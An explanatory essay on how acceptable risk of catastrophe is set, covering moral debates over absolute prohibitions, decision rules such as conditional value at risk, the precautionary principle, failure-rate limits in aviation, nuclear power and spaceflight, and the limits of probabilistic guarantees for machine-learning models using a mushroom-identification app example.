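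Another possibility is to limit the risk to each person rather than the total risk. A justice system is sure to punish somebody innocent each year, but the risk to any one innocent person is small. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Under a limit of 10% per person, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city. Anderson and colleagues want to give every can of food the same protection, which is also a limit per unit. This works well enough when cans fail separately, but it doesn't account for how many people one faulty batch could poison.

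A different reply is to make the rule about design rather than outcomes. A bank can't guarantee that no employee will ever steal a million dollars, but it can require, without exception, that no employee be able to transfer that much alone. This rule doesn't paralyse the bank, because it can always comply. The moral counterpart is the doctrine of double effect. In its absolute form, the doctrine forbids *intending* to harm the innocent but not causing such harm as a side effect, and people usually know what they intend even when they don't know what will happen.

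Huemer doubts that this solves the problem, because a person can intend to harm somebody without knowing whether the victim is innocent, which raises the question of probability again. The bank faces a milder version of it. An auditor can be nearly sure that the software requires two signatures, but can't be as sure that nobody has found a way around this, and two employees can still steal the money together. A design rule is therefore a practical way to be absolute about something people control, but it doesn't reduce the chance of the outcome to zero.

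Huemer would give up the idea that any moral reason has infinite weight. If the reason not to punish an innocent person has a large but finite weight W, then a probability p of punishing one gives a reason of weight p × W not to punish. When p is near 1, only extreme circumstances would outweigh that reason. But this makes the prohibition a very weighty consideration that others can outweigh, which is what Anscombe denied.

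### Four rules applied to one choice

Anyone who accepts some risk still has to choose between plans with different risks. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) compare several ways to make this choice, and four of them can give completely different answers in a simple case.

Imagine a company that uses a flammable solvent. Plan A stores the solvent in several small tanks. Plan B stores it in a single large tank beside a town, with better fire protection. Plan C puts a large tank on a remote site, which costs much more. Plan D replaces the solvent with a costly substitute that can't burn. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

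| Plan | Running cost | Chance of a fire | Further loss in a fire | Expected loss | Average of the worst 1% of years | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 200 | 400 | 3 | 201 | 401 |
| B | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 | 302 | 3,002 |
| C | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20.1 | 30 | 1,020 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Plan A has the lowest *expected loss*, which is a good reason to choose it if the company owns hundreds of such sites and can easily pay for an occasional fire. For a company that would go bankrupt after losing $400 million, the average is misleading. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to ride in a self-driving car after hearing that its average behaviour is not to crash. The company could add the value of its own survival to the cost of a fire, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that such adjustments can easily become "cost function hacking",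 and that a careless choice can make a robot behave irrationally.

Engineers often cap the *probability* of failure instead, which they call a chance constraint. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) applies such caps to rare catastrophes, where the permitted probability is typically below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the company allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing over $100 million in a year, and picks the plan with the lowest expected loss among those that pass. Plan A fails, so the company picks plan B, even though plan B has a higher expected loss and a worst possible loss over seven times as large. This happens because the cap limits only how likely a loss over $100 million is, not how large that loss can be. Majumdar and Pavone consider caps suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, but not where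 the size of the loss varies.

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. For plan A, half of the worst 1% of years have a fire and cost 401, and the other half are ordinary and cost 1, so the average is 201. Plan C has the lowest figure, at 30. In 2014, international banking regulators changed their guidelines to use this measure for market risk. The measure it replaced, like the cap, does not reflect the size of losses beyond a certain point. Researchers who train software by trial and error also use conditional value at risk. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), limiting it can keep a medical treatment policy from causing rare but severe side effects that a limit on the overall average would miss.

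The best plan depends on how large a share of years, counted from the worst, the company averages. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that conditional value at risk approaches the worst case as this share shrinks to zero. When the share includes all years, conditional value at risk equals the expected loss. In the example, plan A is best if the company averages more than the worst 10% of years, plan C is best between 10% and 0.5%, and plan D is best below 0.5%, so plan B is never best.

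*Worst-case choice*, also known as maximin, means picking the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Here that is plan D, whose expected cost is 37 million dollars a year higher than plan A's. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. Worst-case choice also depends on which outcomes people think of. Plan D has no bad outcome in the table only because nobody has listed one, such as a poisonous leak of the substitute.

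For a single site whose owner could not survive a large fire, conditional value at risk, the average of the worst cases, seems the most informative of the four measures because it reflects both how likely and how bad the fires are. But it requires an estimate of the size of losses that may never have happened. If the losses have a tail with an infinite average, like the insurer's, both the expected loss and the conditional value at risk are infinite for every plan, so neither can help anyone choose. A cap on the probability still works in that case, and someone who has no idea of the probabilities can still compare worst cases.

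### Precaution against catastrophe

People who favour precaution often have in mind the last situation, where nobody can estimate the probabilities. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, states a mild version of the idea, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Taleb and colleagues go much further. If an action might cause severe harm to the public worldwide, they would forbid it until its supporters show with near-certainty that it is safe.

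Their main reason is that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful. A record without disasters shows little about a danger that would leave no survivors to learn from it. They add that doubts about a scientific model, such as a climate model, should make people more careful, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it gives no guidance because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others untreated. Taleb and colleagues answer that they restrict the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. A pedestrian killed crossing the road does not cause other pedestrians to die, so the principle doesn't apply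 to crossing roads. They say Sunstein overlooks this difference between local harm and global ruin.

Taleb and colleagues' answer deals with roads, but much then depends on which harms they consider global. They include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and cross with wild ones, and large parts of the world eat them. Sunstein replies in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that strict regulation of such crops could eliminate a cheap source of food for very poor people, and says this example now looks badly out of date. Taleb and colleagues compare the argument from hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty, and say that better agricultural policies would feed poor people without the risk. But the comparison assumes that the crops are dangerous. The case for a ban needs some evidence that they could cause harm, as well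 as evidence that the harm could spread.

Sunstein supports precaution too, within limits. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, he recommends that they pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For example, a city unsure whether it will need an old railway line could pay to keep the land free of buildings for ten years while it finds out. For possible catastrophes, he recommends special precautions against the worst case.

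In his later article, he asks when worst-case choice makes sense if nobody can assign probabilities. He starts with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If the chances are unknown, most people would take the second option, because they give up only $50 to avoid being shot. Gardiner draws on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about the extra gains, and she can hardly accept the worst outcome.

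Sunstein notes that real cases seldom meet the condition about gains. Preventing every worst case from a pandemic could mean ordering people to stay at home indefinitely, and preventing every worst case from artificial intelligence would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards known to be up to 90% likely. If it spends everything on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for the hazards that will probably happen.

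Sunstein disagrees with economists who object that worst-case choice requires infinite aversion to risk. He thinks the objection wrongly assumes that people know the probabilities. Someone with a known 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome would be foolish to consider only the terrible outcome, but might not be if the probabilities were unknown. Sunstein accepts, though, that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, and sometimes they can decide without any probabilities. A safety rule that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion.

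When regulators don't know the probabilities, Sunstein would have them ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much they would give up by avoiding the worse one. For example, if one option's result could fall between −5 and 10 and another's between −6 and 15, choosing by the worst case favours the first. That is reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if people would hardly notice it. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for artificial intelligence, when the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if some of the measures later prove unnecessary.

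People can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything, so Gardiner limits his precautionary principle to realistic threats. But as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must already have some idea of its probability. Regulators who follow Gardiner's principle therefore still have to decide how small a chance to ignore.

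## How industries set a permitted rate for catastrophes

No aircraft or reactor can be guaranteed never to fail, so regulators choose a failure rate low enough to count as "never" in practice. Civil aviation regulators chose one in a billion per flight hour, and they have recorded where that figure came from.

### Severity and probability in aviation

US rules require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how a manufacturer can show this. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's *failure conditions*, the states that one or more failures could cause, such as a loss of all electrical power. It then assigns each condition to a severity class, and conditions in more severe classes must be less likely.

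| Class | Effect | Permitted likelihood in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable: may happen in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote: unlikely in the life of any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
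| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Starting from minor conditions, the permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 with each more severe class. Manufacturers don't have to calculate the rate for minor conditions, because ordinary industry practice already keeps them rare enough. For catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a result of 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

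The probability is the average number of times the condition is expected to occur per flight hour, over the life of every aircraft of the type. A manufacturer usually can't lower it by pointing out that a difficult situation is rare. If an aircraft can land in very poor visibility, the analyst normally assumes poor visibility on every flight, although the FAA accepts standard probabilities for some conditions.

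The words and the numbers in the table don't always match. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours, a condition at the 10⁻⁹ limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, so it is reasonable not to expect it. With 10,000 aircraft, the chance is about 45%. The FAA gives priority to the words, so a calculated 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

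### Where 10⁻⁹ came from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly 10% of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such accidents together. But adding up the probability of every hazard in an aircraft was a great deal of work. So they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

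10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. Limiting the rate of each condition also doesn't limit the total, because an aircraft can have any number of conditions. One with 1,000 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would average a severe accident every million hours from its systems alone, which is the rate the British regulators started with for all causes. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which gives the same derivation, notes that the European regulator plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If an air taxi had only 20 catastrophic conditions, its permitted total would be a fifth of that for an airliner with 100.

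Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If every jet had the same condition at the limit, that condition would occur about once in 13 years. A hundred such conditions would cause about eight catastrophes a year. Boeing counts only 31 fatal accidents from all causes between 2016 and 2025, or about three a year. Real aircraft must therefore have fewer than 100 conditions at the limit, or most of their conditions must occur far less often than the limit allows.

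The accident rate has fallen far since the 1960s. At one severe accident per million hours, today's fleet would have 78 a year. A regulator who repeated the British calculation with Boeing's count of three fatal accidents in 2025 would get a limit of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. (Boeing excludes the crash of Air India Flight 171 because its cause was still unclassified at publication. Including it gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹.) The FAA has kept 10⁻⁹ because aircraft remain acceptably safe in service, and it says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate.

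Accident statistics do not show a rate as low as 10⁻⁹. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports 1.03 accidents per million jet flights in 2025. But the most common accidents that year were tail strikes, landing gear events, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground, and most such accidents kill nobody.

### Limits in other industries

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic safety equipment, such as a sensor and valve that shut off the fuel to an overheating boiler. It sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, with level 4 the strictest. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) surveys the standard's limits alongside those of many other industries.

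For nuclear reactors, regulators set separate figures for damage to the core and for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff proposed 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage (NRC 1997). The figure for a large early release is 10⁻⁵, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

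NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| What the figure limits | Permitted figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | per flight hour |
| Dangerous failure of a safety function needed more than once a year, or continuously (levels 1, 2, 3, 4) | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁸ | per hour |
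| Failure of a safety function needed once a year or less (levels 1, 2, 3, 4) | 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ | per demand |
| Core damage in a US reactor | 10⁻⁴ | per reactor-year |
| Large early release from a US reactor | 10⁻⁵ | per reactor-year |
| Loss of a NASA crew | 1 in 270, or 3.7 × 10⁻³ | per mission |

These figures don't mean much unless we know the exposure, so ranking them by size can mislead. Suppose a boiler overheats once in ten years and has a level 3 shut-off valve that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The boiler will overheat with no working valve about once in 10,000 years. If it overheated every month, this would happen about once in 83 years with the same valve. For functions needed more than once a year, the standard therefore sets a rate per hour instead. Level 3 then allows one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running.

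The reactor figures depend on exposure in the same way. At a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, a single reactor would have one event every 10,000 years on average, and a country with a hundred such reactors would have one every century.

Converting these rates to hours can still mislead, because the danger is not spread evenly over a trip. NASA's 1 in 270 comes to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a ten-day mission. For a six-month mission the hourly figure is about 18 times lower, though the crew are just as likely to die. Much of the danger is in the launch and the return, so a longer stay in orbit mostly adds safer hours to the average. Aircraft accidents are also unevenly spread, and in Boeing's list of 36 jet accidents in 2025, 16 happened on landing and only six in cruise. The International Federation of Airworthiness argues that time exposed to a risk is the measure most relevant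 to people's lives. That is reasonable for comparing flying with other activities, but a passenger choosing between one long flight and two short ones should also count the landings.

The limits also cover different events. The aviation limit covers a single failure condition, and NASA's covers everything that could kill the crew. The nuclear limit covers damage to the reactor core, which might not kill anyone.

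One way to compare these rates fairly is by the yearly risk to one person. The British regulators allowed systems, in total, to cause one catastrophe every 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would run a risk of about 1 in 12,500. MIRI estimates very roughly that the highest risk well-run refineries routinely accept from any single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, which is close to the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. An astronaut who flies one mission in a year accepts about 46 times the pilot's risk.

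### Why the limits differ

Astronauts knowingly accept the danger of a launch, but people who live near the site mostly don't get to choose. US launch rules reflect this difference. Zamalloa-Chion reports that they limit the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, but allow ten times that for each member of the operations staff. British nuclear limits also allow workers a higher radiation dose than people off site. A fault likely to occur more than once in 1,000 years may give a worker on the site up to 20 millisieverts, but someone outside it only 1. For faults rarer than once in 10,000 years, the limits rise to 500 millisieverts for workers and 100 for people off site.

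The permitted rate also depends on how many people are exposed and how much warning they get. According to Zamalloa-Chion's figures, the main US building standard allows a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 8,000 for a storage shed, 1 in 33,000 for an ordinary house or office, and 1 in 200,000 for a hospital, if the failure is neither sudden nor widespread. For a house or office, the limit drops to 1 in 1.4 million if the failure is sudden and spreads through the building, since the occupants would have little chance to get out.

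People will accept a high risk if the benefit is large and there is no safer way to get it. A surgeon can reasonably offer an operation that kills one patient in a hundred if the disease would otherwise kill half of them. Nobody would accept the same risk from a headache pill when a safer one is available. A limit that is too strict can also do harm. If cutting the permitted failure rate of airliners tenfold doubled ticket prices, some passengers would drive instead, and more of them might die than if they had flown.

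The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two health goals: a nuclear plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of accidental death, and less than 0.1% to that of death from cancer. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, from What is Nuclear, puts the accidental death rate at 50 per 100,000 people a year, so a plant may add 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Checking this directly would require estimating how a release would spread and whom it would reach, so the NRC uses the figures for core damage and large early release as substitutes, which are easier to check. A plant with one large early release in 100,000 years would still meet the accidental death goal if each release had a 5% chance of killing a given neighbour. EPRI reports that recent studies of severe accidents show significant margins between these substitutes and the health goals, so a plant that meets the substitutes is probably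 well inside the goals.

The NRC had more trouble with a third figure, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for any large release, which its policy statement had proposed for further study (NRC, 1998). Applying the limit required a clear definition of a large release. According to NRC's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009), the staff could not find a simple definition that wasn't several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and in 1993 the commissioners voted unanimously to stop trying.

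Countries also set different limits for nuclear accidents. In Zamalloa-Chion's survey, the US and Japan allow core damage at a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year and a large release at 10⁻⁵, while France and Russia allow 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Different definitions of a large release may explain part of the hundredfold gap in that limit. But at least some of it is probably national habit, since France and Japan are unlikely to differ that much in how they value lives.

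### Accidents that kill many people at once

The aviation limit is the same for a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill 500. Regulators of dams and flood defences often make the limit depend on the death toll. They use an *F-N curve*, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and the curve has to stay below it.

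Imagine a chemical plant with three possible accidents, and two versions of the limit:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency | Expected deaths a year | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly (F) | Limit of 0.02/N | Limit of 0.02/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01011 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Explosion | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Gas cloud | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

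Under the 0.02/N limit, accidents that are ten times as deadly have to be ten times as rare. On logarithmic axes, this limit is a straight line with a slope of −1. Zamalloa-Chion notes that on the US Bureau of Reclamation's chart for dams, a line with that slope represents a constant average loss of life per year. The plant easily meets the 0.02/N limit. Under the 0.02/N² limit, accidents that are ten times as deadly have to be a hundred times as rare. The plant fails this limit because of the gas cloud, although fires kill ten times as many people on average.

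People who favour the steeper limit say that one accident with 100 deaths does more harm than 100 accidents with one death each. The local hospital may run out of beds for the injured. Children may lose both parents and every relative who could have taken them in. A town can recover from a fatal fire every few years, but might not recover from losing most of its working adults at once. Extinction is the most extreme case, because nobody would be left to recover.

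The case against the steeper limit is that each victim loses as much whether or not others die at the same time. Suppose the company can afford either to halve the number of fires, saving 0.005 lives a year, or to make the gas cloud a fifth as likely, saving 0.0008. The steeper limit requires the second option, so the money saves only about a sixth as many lives as it would if spent on fires. The company could also comply by replacing the plant with ten smaller ones, each with the same chance of a gas cloud but only ten people in its path, though this wouldn't change the expected number of deaths from gas clouds.

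Some groups might well prefer to share a single risk of death rather than run separate ones, even when each person's own risk is the same. If 100 workers each run an independent 1% risk, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them dies. If they share a single 1% risk, there is a 99% chance that everyone lives and a 1% chance that everyone dies.

Large accidents do wider harm, such as crowding hospitals, but not enough to justify a slope of −2, which in effect counts each death in a 100-death accident as heavily as 100 separate deaths. A regulator could instead estimate the wider harm and add it to the cost of the accident. Doubt about the probabilities is a better reason for a steep limit. The plant has probably had enough fires to establish their rate, but the frequency of the gas cloud is calculated, and the true figure could be ten or a hundred times higher.

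### A target for an argument

Most of the low figures in these standards are calculated, like the one for the gas cloud. No manufacturer flies a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so manufacturers argue that the rate is low enough, usually by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one part has already failed unnoticed, and the other part fails once in a million hours. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two figures gives a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one catastrophe in a billion hours.

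Such a calculation can leave out pilots' mistakes, because the FAA considers it infeasible to put a number on them. If the crew should be able to recognise a warning, and the response wouldn't overload them, the analyst may assume that they respond correctly. A result of 10⁻⁹ may therefore make no allowance for a crew that misreads the warning. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. Where it does use a probability, the FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. It separately forbids designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe.

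Nuclear regulators treat their figures with similar caution. An NRC policy paper says the safety goals are for general use and not for decisions about specific licences. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the US figures as a guide to decisions rather than a formal requirement. However, a proposed rule for new kinds of reactor would require applicants to choose a measure of overall risk and show that they meet it. NRC staff noted in 1997 that, in practice, they had not said how confident anyone should be that a plant met the goals. This is a serious gap, because a plant with a 99% chance of being well within the limit is very different from one that meets it only on a best guess.

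The nuclear risk analyst George Apostolakis says that risk assessments inform decision-makers about the current state of knowledge rather than predict the future. He also thinks worldwide accident statistics are of little use to regulators, because they treat past, present and future reactors as interchangeable. That is a fair objection, since engineers change their designs after an accident. But if large numbers of reactors with a calculated rate of 10⁻⁴ kept melting down every few years, the calculations would be hard to believe.

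MIRI puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches at about 1%, nearly three times NASA's threshold. That figure covers crewed launches in general, so it doesn't prove that any particular spacecraft misses the threshold, but it is a reason to examine closely the argument that the next one meets it.

Zamalloa-Chion suspects that when failures happen under these standards, someone probably hadn't followed the standard, though he admits this is hard to establish. Most commercial botulism outbreaks fit this pattern. If he is right, the calculated rate applies to a system built and run correctly, and the real rate depends mostly on how often people fail to build or run it that way.

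He also worries that regulators will ask for "fake low probabilities" and that AI companies will respond with clever arguments that their chance of causing human extinction is one in ten billion. A company that has to show 10⁻⁹ to sell its product has a strong incentive to look for assumptions that give 10⁻⁹, and a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic won't notice.

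## What a probabilistic guarantee says about a small region

A reviewer can check every step of a failure-rate calculation and still not know which inputs cause the failures. This problem is common with machine-learning models because their developers often can't infer a model's reliability from the reliability of its parts. They rely instead on a *probabilistic guarantee*, a statement that failure has at most a given probability under stated assumptions about the inputs. Such a guarantee can be correct even if the model fails on every input in a small region.

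### One error in a thousand

Imagine a phone app that tells people from a photograph whether a wild mushroom is edible. About one photograph in 100,000 shows a death cap, which can kill anyone who eats it. These photographs are the critical region. The developers want to show that the app is wrong on at most one photograph in 1,000 overall.

The usual form for such a claim comes from *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct":

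P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the app's error rate and ε is the limit on it, set at 0.001. The developers have to judge the error rate from a random sample, which might be unusually easy, and δ limits the chance that the sample is misleading. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, recommend guarantees of this form for safety-critical systems with learned parts. They note that err is the same quantity as the failure rate per demand in IEC 61508, the standard for equipment such as boiler shut-off valves.

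Suppose the app makes no mistakes on 10,000 random photographs. An app with an error rate above 0.001 would pass this test less than once in 20,000 tries, so the developers can claim ε = 0.001 with over 99.99% confidence. But an app that calls every death cap edible, and is right about everything else, has an error rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the limit. The chance that 10,000 random photographs include no death cap is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Even if one death cap appears and causes the only error, the developers can still claim ε = 0.001 with over 99.9% confidence.

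The guarantee covers the average error rate over all inputs, so it doesn't determine how the errors are distributed. If a region has probability q, the error rate inside it can be as high as ε/q, or 100% if that is lower. For death caps, ε/q is 0.001/0.00001 = 100. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the guarantee sets no limit there. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on death caps this way, the developers would need an ε of one in ten million. A smaller δ doesn't help, because it only makes them more confident that the average error rate is at most ε.

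Suppose the app becomes popular in an area with many death caps, and their share of the photographs rises a thousandfold, to one in a hundred. The app hasn't changed, but it is now wrong on 1% of its inputs, ten times the limit. In a million uses, the expected number of death caps it calls edible rises from 10 to 10,000.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* lets a model give a list of possible answers, and limits how often the list omits the right one:

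P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

X is a new input, Y is the right answer, C(X) is the list, and α is the permitted rate of omissions.

Suppose the app names the species. The developers take 999 labelled photographs that they didn't use in training, and score each one by how improbable the app rated the correct species. The highest of these scores becomes the cutoff. For a new photograph, the app lists every species whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 999, its score for the correct species is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand. The list omits the correct species only if that score is the highest, which has a probability of at most 0.001.

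This works for any model, since a poor one gives longer lists. But the probability is an average over both the 999 photographs and the new one, and it is not guaranteed to hold for any particular kind of photograph. Every list for a photograph of a death cap could omit the death cap, and the lists overall would still include the right species more than 99.9% of the time. The death cap lists might even be short, which a user would probably take as a sign of certainty.

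### Probabilistic robustness

A model is *robust* if small changes to an input don't change its output much. Local robustness means the model gives the same answer for one chosen input and for everything within a distance r of it. Global robustness requires the same around every possible input. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider the global version too strong to be useful, because most real networks would fail it. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between two answers are enough to cause a failure.

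They propose *probabilistic robustness* instead:

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are two random inputs from the input distribution, f gives the model's output, and the double bars measure distance. If the two inputs are close, their outputs must almost always be close too, and L sets how close. This guarantee averages over pairs of similar inputs. It doesn't identify which pairs break the rule or ensure that the outputs are correct. An app that confidently called every death cap edible would satisfy the rule, because it would treat similar death caps alike.

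To check a network, Mangal and colleagues first find a deliberately oversized set of input pairs that might break the rule. They then sample from this set to estimate what fraction of its pairs actually break the rule. This is a form of *importance sampling*, which needs far fewer samples because it takes most of them from a rare region and corrects for that afterwards. They had not evaluated the method on real networks when they published it.

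### Formal verification

A *worst-case guarantee* is a statement that no input in a defined set causes a failure, and *formal verification* tries to prove one mathematically. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, write the condition as

min f(x) > 0, over all x in C

where C is the set of inputs and f is positive whenever the model's answer is right. C often contains every input that differs from one chosen input by at most a small amount in each number, such as the brightness of each pixel. There is no averaging, so one bad input in C is enough to break the condition. But a proof about one photograph of a death cap covers only slight changes to that photograph, and leaves open what the app does with a photograph of another death cap.

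Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore often calculate a lower limit on f instead. If that limit is above zero, so is the minimum. In a toy network by Marzari and colleagues, the output ranges from −33 to about 19, but a simple method that tracks each unit's range separately gives −56 to 32. That method couldn't prove that the output stays above −40, although it does. Verifiers can get tighter limits by splitting C into smaller pieces, but this takes more time. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods of this kind could handle up to about 10,000 hidden units, while modern networks have millions.

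To speed up the process, Marzari and colleagues run random inputs from C through the network, record the range of values at each unit, and use these ranges in place of the much wider calculated ones. With at least 99% confidence, they could certify input changes up to 3.62 times as large as strict worst-case methods could. Some inputs may still produce values outside the sampled ranges, so they use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small observations, to bound how far outside the ranges those values fall. Sampling gives useful answers where strict verifiers give none, but it also brings back some of the original difficulty, because a sample can easily miss a tiny pocket of inputs on which the network behaves differently.

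### Counting and mapping the unsafe inputs

A verifier that finds a failure normally returns one bad input and stops. Developers can't tell from this whether the failure is an isolated one or part of a large unsafe area. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count the failures and calculate a *violation rate*:

violation rate = number of unsafe inputs in the set ÷ number of all inputs in the set

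Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a small example with 10,201 inputs, it finds 8,951 unsafe ones, a violation rate of 87.7%. Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard as finding one, so they also provide a faster method that estimates the rate by following randomly chosen halves.

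They tried both methods on ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. One requirement is that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network should not give "clear of conflict" the highest of its five scores (a high score marks a bad option). For one of the networks, the exact count had not finished after 24 hours. The faster method took four hours and put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence.

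The violation rate counts every input in the set equally, however often it occurs in use. The network could break the requirement in most real encounters or in none, depending on how many of them fall in the unsafe 2.35%. The rate can help developers compare two networks that both have failures, but they also need the input distribution to predict how often either will fail.

The location of the unsafe inputs also matters. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) divide the input space into boxes and test 3,500 random points in each. They mark a box as safe if all its points are safe and as unsafe if all are unsafe. If the results are mixed, they split the box and test again. For one ACAS Xu network, this took 27 seconds and produced 2,462 safe boxes that covered 97.5% of the set. Developers could retrain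 the network on the rest, or stop it from acting there.

The method provides 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of any box marked safe is unsafe. This is useful for mapping large unsafe areas. But if a critical region filled 0.001% of a box and the network failed on all of it, all 3,500 samples would fall outside that region about 97% of the time. The box would then be marked safe, and the guarantee would still hold, because the region is 500 times smaller than the permitted 0.5%.

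### How a rare region becomes common

The share of death caps in the app's photographs can rise through natural distribution shift. The app might spread to a new country, or a wet autumn might produce more death caps. Such changes are unrelated to the app's mistakes, so they are as likely to make a bad region rarer as more common. Developers can often notice them by comparing recent photographs with the test photographs.

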